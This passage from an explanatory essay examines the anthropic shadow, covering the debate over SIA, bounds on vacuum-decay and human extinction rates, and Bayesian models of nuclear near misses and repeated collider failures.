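Thomas acknowledges two drawbacks of his approach. The first, which doesn't trouble him, is that before people know who they are, they should be extremely confident in a long future. He finds the second harder to dismiss. If the universe is large enough, it may contain exact duplicates of me and my surroundings, and then even my complete evidence fits more than one person. In his example, a possible future contains a million distant groups of duplicates of the 100 billion people who would exist if humanity died out early. I should then be extremely confident of that future, even if I know everything about my surroundings that telescopes can show. Thomas accepts this conclusion and adds that it doesn't affect ordinary coin tosses as long as they don't change the expected number of duplicates.

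SIA has a similar problem. If two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers, SIA implies that theory is almost certainly true before anyone runs an experiment to compare them. Philosophers call someone who reasons this way a presumptuous philosopher.

An approach based on known chances has a further limit. The Earth's true eruption rate is an unknown constant, and nobody knows the chance that it is high. Thomas can say how probable a history is for each possible rate, but people still need a prior for the rate itself. Thomas suggests that when people judge how plausible a hypothesis is, they usually assume they know who they are. If so, their prior needs no further adjustment for the number of observers. Someone who meant their prior to describe complete ignorance about their own identity would still have to decide whether to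 follow SIA. That decision makes little difference to the anthropic shadow, since both SSA and SIA already give the answer Thomas wants in Taylor's example.

### Does SIA fully compensate for the shadow?

Turchin accepts that SIA weakens the argument for the anthropic shadow but denies that it removes the shadow completely. He imagines two groups of 100 planets. One group has no catastrophes, while catastrophes destroy all but one planet in the other. An observer who doesn't know which group they are in is 100 times as likely to be in the safe one. Turchin considers this a strong argument against extreme cases, such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years.

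Turchin's toy example of planets sterilised at random shows how strong this effect can be. If half of the remaining planets are sterilised every 200 million years instead of every 100 million, about 6 million times as many (2^22.5) are still habitable after 4.5 billion years. Turchin mistakenly gives this ratio as 500 million, but even the correct figure should make anyone who started out undecided between the two rates almost certain of the slower one.

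One of his objections is that dangerous planets may have been far more numerous to begin with. Suppose 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of survival and 10 are certain to survive. About 100 of the dangerous planets will survive, along with all 10 safe ones, so an observer probably lives on a dangerous planet that got lucky. The arithmetic is correct, but survival is still informative. It reduces the odds that the planet is dangerous from 1,000 to 1 to 10 to 1, the full factor of 100 that Bayes's rule requires. The observer should still think their planet is probably dangerous because the starting odds were so high, just as a doctor with strong prior evidence for a diagnosis can remain fairly confident of it after a negative test.

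Turchin also argues that some dangers may be unavoidable on any planet where intelligent life can evolve. Impacts may have created the Moon and brought water to the Earth, and one cleared the way for mammals by killing the dinosaurs. If every habitable planet needs impacts, observers can't live in a world without them, so there is a minimum level of danger that SIA can't remove. This is a good reason to reject very low impact rates, but survival can still help people choose among the rest.

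Turchin's third objection could reverse SIA's usual conclusion, because dangerous universes may produce more life. If life can spread between stars, a universe with closely packed stars might have a billion times as many living planets, but also more frequent impacts. Even if only one in a million of these planets survived, there would be a thousand times as many survivors as in a safer universe where every living planet survived. SIA would then give more weight to the dangerous universe. This conclusion would follow from the weight SIA gives to large populations, not from any rule that survivors should ignore their survival. It also depends on a speculative link between how easily life spreads and how often catastrophes happen.

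Turchin suggests that SIA may leave a bias of about a factor of ten, but he offers this as an opinion and admits that it is hard to say where the balance lies without data. Elsewhere in the paper, he argues that the minimum shadow could be many orders of magnitude larger. The most relevant evidence he cites is a set of computer simulations by the Earth scientist Toby Tyrrell, in which chance played a significant part in whether Earth-like planets stayed habitable. Such simulations can help people choose a prior for how dangerous a planet is, but they don't give its inhabitants a reason to ignore the evidence of their own survival.

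## Estimates of natural extinction rates built to avoid the bias

Two research groups worried about the anthropic shadow and tried to estimate natural risks in ways it could not distort. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) estimated the risk of catastrophes that sterilise whole planets, and *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimated the risk of human extinction. Both groups conclude that the natural risks are very low, and under most assumptions their corrections change the result by less than a factor of two. Thomas argues that neither group needed a correction.

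### Planets whose loss people would have survived

The simplest way to avoid the bias is to study objects whose destruction would have left people alive to notice it. Some people feared that the Brookhaven collider might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that turns ordinary matter into more of its own kind. If cosmic rays had turned Neptune into a black hole or a ball of strange matter, its mass would still pull on the other planets, and astronomers would have found it in Neptune's orbit. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore infer that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has been destroyed in either way in 4.6 billion years.

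Both sides of the dispute can use this evidence. If such catastrophes strike any given planet once every τ years on average, the probability that a planet lasts t years is e^(−t/τ). People who accept the anthropic shadow leave this probability out for the Earth but have to include it for other planets, such as Neptune. The other seven planets in the solar system have lasted about 32 billion years in total. If they all face the same risk as the Earth and their fates are independent, the probability that all seven are intact is e^(−32/τ), with τ in billions of years. This probability is below 5% if τ is less than about 10.7 billion years, which gives a 95% lower bound on τ that doesn't depend on the Earth's survival.

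The planets' fates may not be independent. A collapsing planet might release black holes or strangelets that then destroyed the Earth, in which case nobody could observe a collapsed Neptune. Tegmark and Bostrom partly address this problem with evidence from further away. Astronomers have watched planets of other stars pass in front of their star and block some of its light, so those planets have not imploded. Stars should also capture dangerous particles more easily than planets do, yet many stars are over 10 billion years old. And if the destruction spread more slowly than light, astronomers would see dark spheres growing in the sky.

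The safety review for the Brookhaven collider, *Review of Speculative “Disaster Scenarios” at RHIC*, uses the Moon in a similar way, treating its survival under cosmic rays as powerful evidence that such collisions don't produce dangerous strangelets. But the Moon is much closer than Neptune, so this evidence avoids the bias only if people could have survived the Moon's conversion into strange matter.

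For asteroid impacts, Ćirković and colleagues doubted that anyone could date enough lunar craters, but described a comparison that needs fewer dates. Geologists could use the Earth's smaller craters, left by impacts too small to have prevented anyone's existence, to extrapolate the expected number of large ones. They could then check the result against the proportions of small and large craters elsewhere in the solar system. One commenter in *Anthropic shadow or the dark dusk of disaster* thought the records of the Moon, Mars and Jupiter showed no heavy bias, but gave no citation.

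Records of this kind are no help with vacuum decay, because nobody can see it coming.

### The Earth's late formation

To estimate the risk of vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay is common, few regions of space last long enough to produce a planet that late, so most observers should find that their planet formed much earlier.

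Suppose that one planet forms 5 billion years after the Big Bang and another forms after 9 billion, and that each needs 4.6 billion years to produce observers. The first planet's region has to escape vacuum decay for 9.6 billion years and the second's for 13.6 billion. If τ is 1 billion years, the later planet is about 2% (e^(−4)) as likely as the earlier one to have observers. If τ is 10 billion years, it is 67% as likely. The 4.6 billion years cancel out of this comparison because both planets need them.

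In general, let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t after the Big Bang, and let f*(t) be the distribution of formation dates that observers find for their own planets. Then

f*(t) ∝ f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

Tegmark and Bostrom prove that this holds however long observers take to evolve, provided the delay follows the same distribution on early and late planets. They take f(t) from simulations that include the build-up of heavy elements, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. For each value of τ, they calculate the share of observers whose planet formed at least as late as the Earth. This share is below 5% if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, below 1% if τ is less than 1.6 billion years and below 0.1% if τ is less than 1.1 billion years. These three times are their lower bounds on τ at 95%, 99% and 99.9% confidence.

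The bounds assume a constant rate of catastrophe. They also depend on the model of planet formation, which Tegmark and Bostrom think could shift the results by about 20%. They expect a more detailed calculation to change the bounds by a factor of order one. The physicist Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out to them that the true constraint from vacuum decay is probably stronger. A bubble of decay that began close enough for light to have reached us would already have arrived. For most of cosmic history, the volume of space and time in which such a bubble could have started grew as the fourth power of the universe's age, t. The probability of escaping decay therefore falls as e^(−(t/τ)^4), which makes surviving planets that formed late even rarer.

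Tegmark and Bostrom also derive a limit on the risk from accelerators. The Brookhaven review suggests that natural collisions would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. If natural collisions cause at most one such disaster per billion years, the yearly risk from accelerators is at most a thousandth of that, or 1 in 10^12. Tegmark and Bostrom call this reassuringly small. The physicist Adrian Kent (2000) had already argued that several commentators on the collider, including the Brookhaven reviewers in their early work, gave too little weight to small risks of catastrophe. With 8 billion people alive, a yearly risk of 1 in 10^12 amounts to 0.008 expected deaths a year, or many more if one counts the future generations who would never live.

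The limit extends to particle accelerators only because the same kinds of collisions happen more often in nature. Nuclear war and engineered microbes have no natural equivalent, so Tegmark and Bostrom exclude dangers that technology makes possible for the first time. They also exclude natural catastrophes that don't sterilise a planet permanently.

Even for natural catastrophes, their figures don't support their conclusion that one is highly unlikely to annihilate life on Earth in the next billion years. If τ were 1.1 billion years, the lowest value their 99.9% bound permits, the chance of annihilation over a billion years would be about 60%. Their figures do support the weaker claim that the risk in any one year, or any one million years, is tiny.

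### Kent's objection

Tegmark and Bostrom first published the argument in *Nature* on 8 December 2005. Eight days later, Kent (2005) responded in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that it contained a fundamental error. Tegmark and Bostrom had claimed that if catastrophes were very frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours. Kent objected that this did not follow from their assumptions.

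However, the factor e^(−t/τ) belongs in the formula only if a catastrophe can ruin a region of space for planets that have yet to form there, as vacuum decay would. A catastrophe that strikes planets one at a time can't destroy a planet before it forms. If strangelets are the danger, the planets that formed after 5 billion and 9 billion years each need to survive only 4.6 billion years from their own formation, and the probability is e^(−4.6/τ) for both. Frequent catastrophes of this kind would make inhabited planets rarer, but the survivors would not tend to have formed any earlier.

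In a revised paper dated 18 December, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and two others for pointing out loopholes in the first version. They now apply the factor to regions of space and rely on it only for vacuum decay. For black holes and strangelets, they rely on the other planets and the old stars. This answers the objection for all three collider disasters, but not for dangers that would kill everything on a planet without changing its mass or orbit. Tegmark and Bostrom point to direct measurements of impacts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, but neither the formation-date argument nor the evidence from other planets would cover an unknown danger of this sort.

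Kent withdrew his note on the date of the revised paper. He promised a new version in the notice that replaced it, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, so his withdrawal doesn't show that the revision satisfied him.

Tegmark and Bostrom's bound on vacuum decay relies on the Earth's measured age and an astronomical model of planet formation, as well as on the fact that we exist. A commentary on BioEd Online compared it to the Doomsday Argument and suggested that it relies on our existence alone. Both arguments depend on treating people as typical members of a reference class, and the bound works only if that class includes observers who live at different times. Under the time-first rule, everyone in the class lives 13.7 billion years after the Big Bang. Their regions of space have all escaped vacuum decay for equally long, whether their planets formed early or late, so the Earth's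 late formation is no evidence about τ. Someone who defends the anthropic shadow with the time-first rule therefore can't rely on this bound.

### Two hundred thousand years of *Homo sapiens*

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the age of the human species to estimate how likely humans are to go extinct from natural causes in any given year. That age reflects every natural danger humans have faced, including those nobody has thought of, which would be left out if the risks from known dangers were simply added up.

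Palaeontologists have dated anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia to about 195,000 years ago. If the yearly rate of extinction, μ, is constant, the likelihood of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare this with the likelihood for a rate of one in 100 million a year, under which survival is almost certain. With a record of 200,000 years, a rate of 6.9 in 100,000 has a relative likelihood of one in a million, and they regard any higher rate as practically impossible. A cut-off of one in ten lowers the limit to 1.2 in 100,000.

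A longer record of human survival lowers the upper limit on the natural extinction rate. The count could start with an older fossil from Morocco, though it has some more primitive features. It could also start when the ancestors of modern humans split from those of the Neanderthals, or when the genus *Homo* first appeared.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Highest yearly risk, cut-off one in ten | Highest yearly risk, cut-off one in a million |
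|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossil from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These limits come from comparing likelihoods, so, as Thomas notes, someone whose prior strongly favoured high rates could still be confident that the rate is above the limit. The same calculation bounds the average rate over the whole period, so the rate need not have been constant. But the limits apply to the present only if the risk has not risen since then.

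Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude nuclear war, man-made climate change and other dangers that earlier humans did not face. Some dangers are partly natural, such as a natural disease that modern travel could spread much further than before. For these, we can still use the record to estimate how much modern conditions would have to add to the risk. Anyone who claims that natural diseases have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year is implying that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk at least 14 times, or 870 times under the strictest limit in the table.

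### How long observers take to arise

A species may need a long time to develop language, writing and science. If so, everyone who can date fossils will find a long record behind them, even if most species like theirs died out early. To allow for this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues let T be the time for which the species lasts and S the time it needs to produce "observers", meaning members who can collect and analyse evidence of their own past. They assume that T and S are independent, and they replace the ordinary likelihood with

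Pr(T > t | T > S, μ)

This is the probability that the species lasts beyond t years, given that it lasts long enough to produce observers.

Their first model treats the arrival of observers as a single chance event with a constant yearly rate. If that rate is high, observers appear early and the correction is negligible. As the rate approaches zero, the corrected likelihood approaches (1 + μt) × e^(−μt). The factor (1 + μt) raises the likelihood of high extinction rates, but it grows far more slowly than the exponential shrinks. Even in this limit, the strict bound rises only from 6.9 to 8.3 in 100,000, and the looser one from 1.2 to 1.9 in 100,000.

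The correction is this small because a high rate of extinction leaves little time for observers to appear. Suppose a species typically needs a million years to produce observers but dies out after 1,000. Almost all such species die out first, and the few that produce observers do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would find a short record. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still strong evidence against such a high rate.

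In two further models, the chance of producing observers rises over time, or the species has to pass through several steps in sequence. With two steps, the scientists in the example would still find a record of only about 2,000 years. As the number of steps grows, though, early success becomes almost impossible and the bias becomes severe. The final model is the extreme case, in which observers always take a fixed time, s. The corrected likelihood is then

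e^(−μ(t − s))

If s is the full 200,000 years, this equals 1 for every rate of extinction, and the record is no evidence at all.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the fixed-time model as implausible. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million (they give it as 1 in 200 million). Explaining the human record this way requires accepting enormous luck in survival while denying that similar luck could have produced scientists early. Models with many steps have almost the same problem. For a 200,000-year record to be typical at the strict limit of 6.9 in 100,000 per year, the model would need about 16 steps, and the chance of observers appearing within the first 10,000 years would be less than one in a trillion.

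They also offer some archaeological evidence. Art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some appeared in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. If some communities were over 100,000 years ahead of others, the timing was probably not fixed. But this shows variation in only one part of the path to science, and doesn't show how early the rest could have happened.

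### Checks against other species and known hazards

Our being here to study extinction depends much less on the survival of other species than on our own, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check their result against how long other species have lasted. Fossil-based estimates for mammals go up to 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, about one-fortieth of their strict limit on the human extinction rate. Among human relatives, *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record.

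If humans are like a typical hominin species, their natural risk of extinction is around one in a million a year. At that rate, they would have about an 82% chance of surviving for 200,000 years, so their survival would be unsurprising and would add little to the evidence from other species. The figure of 1 in 14,000 is a cautious upper bound, and related species provide a far better basis for a best guess. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous and widespread and eat a varied diet.

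The known hazards are also mostly too rare to conflict with the limits. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million. The possible exception is volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres, which by one estimate happen once every 17,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe this rate as above their strict limit, but it is 5.9 in 100,000 a year, which is just below that limit. The rate is well above their looser limit of 1 in 87,000.

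This would matter if most such eruptions could end humanity, but the evidence from Toba suggests they could not. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Genetic studies show no population collapse at the time among other great apes, except possibly eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. If Toba had nearly killed every human, and people had survived only by luck, we would expect more signs of disaster among the other apes.

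Evidence from past catastrophes is a less independent check than evidence from other species, because Ćirković and colleagues think the anthropic shadow could hide very large impacts at any time in the last 541 million years or so, the same period covered by the count of mass extinctions.

### What the corrections leave out

Thomas argues that both groups mistakenly took the existence of observers as given and asked what the rest of the evidence added. But the existence of observers is itself evidence about the rate of catastrophe, and people also know when they arose.

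In the human case, people know that the species has lasted 200,000 years and that it produced observers within that time. The likelihood of both facts together is

Pr(T ≥ 200,000 and S ≤ 200,000 | μ) = F × e^(−200,000μ)

where F is the probability that a species produces observers within 200,000 years if it lasts that long. F may be large or tiny, but it is the same for every value of μ and cancels when one rate is compared with another. This leaves the ordinary likelihood that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues started with. Thomas concludes that the record favours a rate of one in 100 million over one of about 7 in 100,000 by a million to one, however long observers take to arise.

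This includes the fixed-time model. Imagine a billion species with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 and another billion with a risk of 1 in 100 million, all of which need exactly 200,000 years to develop science. About two of the first billion and about 998 million of the second would survive that long. Scientists in every surviving species would find a record of the same length, but nearly all of them would belong to species with the lower risk. The corrected likelihood is 1 at both risk levels, so it leaves out this difference in the number of survivors.

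Thomas also rejects the reasoning behind the correction. Human observers may have been bound to find a long past, but they could learn this only from biology and history. If they discover that science takes 200,000 years to develop, and know that they are scientists, they can infer that their species has survived at least that long. He considers that good evidence of a low extinction rate.

His calculation assumes that S and T are independent, as the original models do. If harsh conditions both killed species and made the survivors more likely to evolve intelligence, F would be larger for higher values of μ and would no longer cancel, so the ordinary likelihood would overstate the evidence for safety. But such a link would be a fact about evolution, and a Martian studying the Earth would have to allow for it too.

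The same reasoning applies to vacuum decay. The evidence is that the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, that observers appeared about 4.5 billion years later, and that no vacuum decay has reached this region in the full 13.7 billion years. In the model, the first two facts are independent of the rate of decay, so only the third is evidence about τ. The likelihood of that third fact is e^(−13.7/τ), which falls below 5% if τ is less than about 4.5 billion years. The table applies the same formula at the other two levels of confidence.

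| Confidence | Lower bound on τ from the Earth's formation date | Lower bound on τ from 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 2.9 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 1.9 billion years |

Thomas's bounds are nearly twice as strict, but vacuum decay is also the case where a defender of the anthropic shadow has the strongest grounds to disagree. On Mars, Jill was safe from the Earth's eruptions, but vacuum decay would reach her within minutes and kill her too. The only observers who could have survived its destruction of this region live too far away ever to learn of it. If the rate of vacuum decay is the same everywhere and the universe is large enough, the 13.7 billion years count fully as evidence under SIA but hardly at all under the time-first rule.

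## Near misses and catastrophes that leave survivors

The more people survive an event, the less the anthropic shadow can hide it from later historians. Vacuum decay would leave nobody on Earth to study it. A nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, and a false alarm in a missile warning system leaves everyone alive.

### Wars that some people survive

Suppose the probability of a nuclear war between 1945 and today was either 90% or 10%, and an analyst starts with even odds between the two. The probability of no such war was 10% on the first hypothesis and 90% on the second. After ordinary Bayesian updating on the fact that no war occurred, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the lower figure.

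The time-first rule, which treats people as random draws from everyone alive today across all worlds, gives weaker odds if many planets share the same risk. Let p be the probability of war. Let s be today's population on a planet that had a war, as a fraction of what it would have been without one. The share of people today who find no war in their past is then

(1 − p) / (1 − p + p × s)

If s is 0.3, this share is 97% when p is 10% and 27% when p is 90%. A past without war therefore favours the lower value of p by only about 3.6 to 1. If s is 0.01, nearly everyone alive today finds a peaceful past at either value of p, and the ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1.

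| Population after a war, compared with peace (s) | People who find no war, if p = 10% | People who find no war, if p = 90% | Odds in favour of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 91% | 11% | 8.3 to 1 |
| 30% | 97% | 27% | 3.6 to 1 |
| 10% | 99% | 53% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 1% | 99.9% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

So even under the time-first rule, a catastrophe that kills one person in ten leaves almost no shadow. As in the Cold War example, the shadow disappears if there is only one planet or if people follow SIA, and the odds are then 9 to 1 for any value of s.

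*Anthropic Arguments and MAD* applies the idea of a surviving fraction, s, to mutually assured destruction (MAD), the doctrine that neither superpower will attack because the other would destroy it in return. It argues that people today oversample the peaceful outcome by the ratio of the population without a war to the population after one, so the closer that ratio is to one, the better the evidence that deterrence worked. This matches the table. s also depends on how far the survivors would have rebuilt by now and on who counts as an observer. Someone who follows Turchin and counts only people who think about such questions could choose a lower s, because a nuclear war would probably have destroyed many university cities.

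Michael Vassar, whose point Taylor reports alongside her Cold War example, argued that if the risk of war was high and most wars leave survivors who rebuild, then most people should find a nuclear war in their past. With p at 90% and s at 0.3, 73% of people alive today would live after a war. Someone who cites the shadow to argue that the risk was 90% has to explain why we are among the other 27%. The argument weakens as wars become deadlier. The two groups are equal when s is one ninth, and with s at 0.01, only about 8% of people would live after a war.

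The shadow is weaker still for a single nuclear explosion. In September 1980, a fuel explosion at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, threw a nine-megaton warhead into the air, and it landed without detonating. If it had detonated, it would have killed a small part of the world's population and left everyone else to record it. So if accidents like this usually ended in a nuclear explosion, we would expect to find one on record. The government might have mistaken such an explosion for an attack and started a war, but the shadow could explain the absence of accidental explosions only if nearly every one would have led to a war that left few survivors. If only half did, the other half would still be on record.

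### Counting alarms

A near miss is an event that would have become a catastrophe if one or a few more things had gone wrong. Near misses leave everyone alive, so historians can count them, but it isn't obvious whether a long list should make people more or less worried.

In a simple model, alarms arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each has a chance d of turning into a disaster. The yearly rate of disaster is λ × d. If there have been k alarms in T years and all of them ended safely, the likelihood is proportional to

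λ^k × e^(−λT) × (1 − d)^k

The first two factors depend only on λ and the last only on d, so an analyst whose priors for the two are independent can estimate them separately. Suppose she starts with flat priors, which treat every value of λ as equally credible and every value of d between 0 and 1 as equally credible. Her mean estimate of λ is then (k + 1)/T, and her mean estimate of d is 1/(k + 2). Multiplying them gives the expected rate of disaster:

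(k + 1) / ((k + 2) × T)

After 80 years without any alarms, she would estimate the risk of catastrophe at about 0.6% a year. With ten safe alarms in that time, the estimate is about 1.1%. Each extra safe alarm raises her estimate of how often alarms happen but lowers her estimate of how dangerous each one is, and the two changes nearly offset each other. Even a thousand safe alarms would raise the yearly risk only to 1.25%.

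If she knows from the start that d is 5%, she learns from ten safe alarms only that alarms are frequent. Her expected rate of disaster rises elevenfold, from about 0.06% a year with no alarms to about 0.7% with ten. An analyst who thinks d is about 5% but is willing to learn falls between these cases. Her prior, used in the middle row of the table, is proportional to (1 − d)^18, which has a mean of 5%.

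| Belief about d at the start | Yearly risk after 80 years with no alarms | Yearly risk after 80 years with ten safe alarms | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any value equally credible | 0.63% | 1.15% | 1.8 times |
| About 5%, but uncertain | 0.06% | 0.46% | 7.3 times |
| Exactly 5% | 0.06% | 0.69% | 11 times |

The flat prior is strange for most purposes. An analyst who holds it and has seen no alarms thinks the first alarm has an even chance of ending in disaster, so her figure for a quiet record is ten times as high as the others.

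The same ten alarms can also be reassuring. If engineers have established that alarms come once every eight years on average, ten of them in 80 years are no surprise, and they provide evidence only about d. With a flat prior for d, the yearly risk is 6.25% before the first alarm and about 1.0% after ten safe ones. Two people can therefore respond to the same near misses in opposite ways without either making a mistake. Someone who was unsure how often things go wrong may raise their estimate of the risk, while someone who was unsure whether the last line of defence would hold may lower theirs. The model applies to any system whose operators count its alarms, including, with some changes, AI systems.

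The anthropic shadow could enter this model if a disaster would kill everyone and an analyst takes her survival as given. She can then find only alarms that ended safely, which arrive at the rate λ × (1 − d), so she should multiply her estimate of λ by 1/(1 − d). If she knows that d is 5%, this raises her estimate of the yearly risk from 0.69% to 0.72%. The correction doubles the estimate only when d reaches 50%.

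Taking survival as given has a much larger effect if an analyst doesn't know d, the chance that an alarm is fatal. Ten safe alarms in 80 years fit a world with an alarm about every eight years, 5% of them fatal. They fit equally well a world with an alarm about every ten months, 90% of them fatal, because both worlds produce about one safe alarm every eight years. The ordinary calculation effectively rules out the second world, because its chance of lasting 80 years is e^(−90), compared with about 59% for the first. An analyst who takes survival as given leaves out those two figures and has only her prior to choose between the worlds. The dispute over near misses is therefore mostly about d.

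### The nuclear record

Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, compiled thirteen cases between 1962 and 2002 in which states came close to using nuclear weapons. Some were false alarms. In November 1979, the American air defence command mistook an exercise tape for a real attack, and the following June a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. In January 1995, the Russian military mistook a research rocket launched from Norway for a missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin. Others were crises that might have escalated, such as the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 and the Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan in 1999.

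Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky and that the risk of inadvertent nuclear use is higher than most people had thought. They point out that individuals often prevented disaster by ignoring protocol. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who declined to confirm a satellite warning of an American attack in September 1983. In October 1962, the Soviet Union sent four submarines towards Cuba, all with authority to launch a nuclear attack without orders from central command, according to *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016). Sandberg describes how the commander of one submarine, with his political officer's support, was close to launching such an attack until Vasili Arkhipov talked him out of it.

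With flat priors, thirteen safe alarms in 80 years give an expected rate of nuclear use of about 1.2% a year. If d is exactly 5%, the rate is about 0.9%. Nuclear use need not lead to a full-scale war.

The model treats the cases as independent, but they were not. Four of the thirteen date from October and November 1962, and at least three of those belong to the Cuban missile crisis. Counting the four as one leaves ten cases and changes the two rates to 1.1% and 0.7%.

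Someone who reads the accounts of the thirteen alarms one at a time might give each a one-in-four chance of ending in nuclear use. If those chances were right and independent, all thirteen would have ended safely only 2.4% of the time. By ordinary statistical reasoning, the estimates should therefore be lower. The rule-of-three reasoning used in surgery gives an upper bound of about 21% on the average chance, and the best guess is lower. A defender of the anthropic shadow can keep the one-in-four figure by arguing that survivors would always find that every alarm had ended safely, but this defence works only for alarms that could have led to a war between the superpowers. Nuclear use in Kashmir or the Middle East would have left most of humanity alive to write about it.

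Much depended on particular people, and Petrov's judgment alone is weak evidence about how a different officer would act. But the thirteen cases involved many different people, and if they were typical of those who hold such posts, their record is evidence about their successors. The greater worry is that the posts themselves have changed, so that a count going back to 1962 mixes old systems with new ones. Chatham House (2022), looking back on the earlier cases, argues that the risk of escalation through misunderstanding is changing, partly because nuclear policy has become more complex.

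Two ordinary selection effects also distort the list, and they would mislead even an observer whose existence didn't depend on human survival. The first is secrecy. Governments can hide a false alarm but could hardly hide a nuclear strike, so the record of alarms is incomplete even though the record of disasters is complete. Conn (2016) warns in *Accidental Nuclear War* that her timeline of close calls is probably very incomplete because it relies on cases the United States has declassified. Lewis and colleagues found little public information about incidents in China or North Korea, but they caution against inferring that there were none.

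The effect of the missing cases again depends on what the analyst knows about d. Suppose ten alarms are on record and another ten are secret. If d is exactly 5%, learning of the secret alarms nearly doubles the estimated risk, from 0.7% to 1.3% a year. With flat priors, the estimate rises only from 1.15% to 1.19%, because all ten secret alarms also ended safely.

The second effect is hindsight, because someone has to decide afterwards which events were close calls and how close they were. A writer can make d look high by stressing that Petrov's superiors expected him to confirm the warning, or low by stressing that they would still have had to order a strike. Details also change as people retell the stories. In his lecture notes, Sandberg describes a bear that set off a false alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin during the Cuban missile crisis and nearly sent nuclear-armed interceptors into the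 air. In a later interview, he places the bear near Winnipeg and the pilots in bombers. Lewis and colleagues don't include the incident among their thirteen. They also leave out the Berlin crisis of 1961, in which they see deliberate strategic hedging rather than misperception, and weapons accidents like the one at Damascus. Different rules for inclusion would give a different k, although with flat priors this would hardly affect the result.

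### What survivors of a dangerous world would remember

If the world had been very dangerous and people had survived by luck, their history might show signs of it. Sandberg looked for such signs with a model in which the world moves at random between levels of international tension. At the most serious level, a nuclear war can break out and end the series.

A version with three levels shows the effect. Suppose 1,000 worlds are in a state of tension. Half relax into peace and half enter a crisis. In the second step, half of the worlds in crisis fall into war and the other half recover, while the peaceful worlds remain safe. Of the 750 remaining worlds, 500 went from tension to peace. Their historians would conclude that tension eases two times out of three, although the true chance was one half. Historians writing before the second step would have found the correct figure. Sandberg reports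 that survivors in his model also find too many moves towards peace, and that the distortion is larger for deadlier models and larger for the distant past than for recent events. He adds that the pattern remains if war leaves some survivors, as long as they are few.

The anthropic shadow implies that the typical survivor of a very dangerous world remembers a quiet history with few narrow escapes, because most worlds that came close to war many times were destroyed.

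If the shadow were strong, near misses should be rare in the years when arsenals were large, because a war fought with more warheads would leave fewer observers. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018) as *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, Sandberg said he had found roughly the opposite. He started from an estimated risk of 0.1% to 1% a year and thought that allowing for the shadow would probably not even double it. He called this a very weak update and said that mistakes are highly likely in arguments of this kind. The comparison is also uncertain because large arsenals on high alert may produce more false alarms, which could hide a shortage of near misses caused by the shadow.

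In the best-known imaginary history of lucky escapes, described by the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, the builders of a particle accelerator can never switch it on because fuses blow, the power fails or a janitor trips over a cable. They eventually realise that the machine destroys the world whenever it works, so the only survivors are people whose machine has failed. Twenty years later, a fault shut down the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva within days of its first beam. Yudkowsky (2008), in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, asked how many such failures it would take to make people suspect that the collider would also destroy the world if it worked.

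One calculation from the online debate starts with odds of a billion to one against the collider destroying the world. If the collider is harmless, each attempt to start it has a one-in-five chance of failing, because the machine is delicate. If it is deadly, survivors are certain to have seen it fail. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds of danger by five, and thirteen in a row would bring them to about even.

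The inference from repeated failures to danger depends entirely on taking survival as given. Imagine 1,000 universes with a deadly collider and 1,000 with a harmless one, where each collider has a one-in-five chance of failing on each attempt. After three attempts, eight of the deadly universes still exist, and their inhabitants have seen three failures. All 1,000 harmless universes still exist, and in eight of them people have also seen three failures. Someone who has seen three failures is equally likely to be in either group, so the failures are no evidence of danger. They aren't evidence of safety either, since the machine has never started. Surviving a successful start would rule out a deadly collider.

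A long run of failures would still need an explanation. If the cause was the same each time, the builders should suspect a design flaw. If the causes looked unrelated, they might suspect sabotage. Both explanations are far more plausible at the outset than the possibility that the machine would end the world if it worked.

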